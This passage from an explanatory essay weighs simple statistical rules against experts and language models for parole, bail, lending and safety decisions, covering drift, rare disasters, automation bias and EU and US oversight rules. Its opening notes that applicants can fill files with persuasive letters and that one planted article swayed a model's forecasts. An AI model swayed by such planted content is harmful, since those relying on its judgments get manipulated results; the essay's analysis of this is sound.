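Using a language model doesn't remove the problem, because an applicant who can't see the model's weights can still fill their file with persuasive letters. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, a single planted article changed the forecast on most questions.

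### Changed conditions

A rule can also go out of date, as the Illinois parole table of 1938 did. The usual remedy is to compare its predictions with new outcomes, but this takes many cases. If a rule predicts 20% and the true rate has risen to 26%, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors after 100 cases, which could easily be chance. After 1,000 cases, it is nearly five. If the rule predicts rearrest within two years, the comparison must also wait at least two years for the outcomes.

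Complicated models go out of date too. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, whose machine learning model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous. Rudin writes that the Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable result. A large gap between the two ratings could have alerted someone to a problem, even if no one knew which rating was right.

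### Disasters with no past cases

Past cases help little in predicting a disaster that has never happened. After 300 comparable operations without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. That may be far too high for a chemical plant or a power grid.

Average accuracy also hides failures on rare events. In one of Lin and colleagues' datasets, 11% of people were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same as a rule that predicted no one would be rearrested for a violent crime.

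Defenders of rules can reply that experts and language models have no record of success with such disasters either. Organizations can also predict near misses, which are more common, or set fixed safety limits based on engineering. These measures are sensible, but safety limits are justified by physics rather than past outcomes, so the case for statistical baselines doesn't extend to these decisions.

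### Decisions with no agreed outcome

Some decisions have no outcome that could prove them right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of deciding whether a legal opinion is correct and how much someone should receive in damages. Judges may also consider deterrence and retribution when they choose a sentence.

An organization can often separate the prediction from the rest of the decision. A rule is useful only for the prediction, because that is the part records can test. For example, a rule may estimate a 30% chance of rearrest, but it can't determine whether 30% is too high to release someone. Decision-makers may also give the risk too much attention because it is the only part of the decision with a number.

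### Being treated as an individual

In a 1942 passage that Recht quotes, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to saying that a delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of similar people reoffended. He argued that this particular person would either reoffend or not, and that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial." The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection in 1952 by pointing out that if every patient is unique, doctors can't learn from their earlier patients either.

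Hill's reply answers the objection about prediction, but people also want a hearing for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A prisoner may reasonably expect someone to listen to his account before deciding whether he stays in prison. A worksheet lets him dispute a recorded fact, but he needs a person who can override the rule if he wants to argue that the fact means something different in his case.

A hearing doesn't require ignoring the rule, however, and a language model that reads his whole file hasn't necessarily given him one.

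### Lost skill and deference

Recht warns that algorithmic decision aids can erode expertise, tire the people who use them and take over their discretion. If experts lost skill, the rules would suffer too, because experts often choose the cues and rate them. A commissioner who only copies numbers may stop noticing facts that belong on the next worksheet.

Overseers may also defer to the simple rule's prediction. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise, because people who trust a system are less likely to notice when it fails. This risk is at least as great with a language model that gives persuasive reasons.

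Courts seem to have had less of this problem so far, since judges often override risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

One remedy is for overseers to record their own estimate before they see the rule's, and to learn the outcome later. In Lin and colleagues' data on violent rearrest, volunteers who learned the outcome after each prediction were right 83% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't. They improved mainly by predicting rearrest less often, so feedback may not help people tell who is riskier.

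### Which objections reach which use

| Objection | Rule decides | Rule sets the starting point | Rule raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed records | Yes | Yes | Partly: alarms go off in the wrong cases |
| Gaming | Yes | Partly | Partly: people can learn to avoid alarms |
| Changed conditions | Yes | Yes, until someone updates the rule | Partly: a rise in alarms may reveal the change |
| Disasters with no past cases | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the alarm is a fixed safety limit |
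| No agreed outcome | Yes | Only if the number crowds out other aims | Little |
| Individual consideration | Yes | Little, if people can present new facts | Little |
| Lost skill | Yes | Partly | Little |
| Deference | No: nobody else is deciding | Yes | Little, if people decide before seeing the number |

Letting the rule decide faces the most objections, though it might give the most accurate predictions, since most people make predictions worse when they override it. For parole, a prisoner's claim to a hearing is a good reason to accept some loss of accuracy. Using the rule as a starting point is easiest to defend when an organization makes the same prediction many times and reliably records the outcome for everyone.

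An alarm faces the fewest objections but also does the least. It can't correct small errors or catch a large error that the rule and the model share. It can also go off too often. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 predictions are seriously wrong, and the alarm goes off for 16 of them and for 98 of the other 980. About six out of seven alarms are then false, and reviewers may stop taking them seriously.

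### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide these systems and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause over-reliance.

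Article 14 doesn't mention a baseline or require anyone to measure whether overrides improve decisions. It also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date at December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

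European data protection law is more relevant when a rule makes the decision. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, whether they come from a worksheet or a language model.

In the United States, bank regulators' 2011 guidance recommended benchmarking, which means comparing a model's results with those from other models or data. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it that April and is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that banks should generally validate a model before first using it, as thoroughly as its complexity and importance require. But American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the regulators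 as saying the guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The new guidance therefore doesn't recommend that a bank using a language model to assess loans test it against a simple scorecard.

Rudin proposes two stricter requirements. The first would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an understandable model performs equally well. This would be hard to enforce, because showing that two models are equally accurate can take thousands of cases, and a seller could always claim a small advantage. The second, weaker requirement would make organizations that introduce a black-box model report how accurate understandable models are on the same task. A parole board considering a language model would then know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using a worksheet instead.
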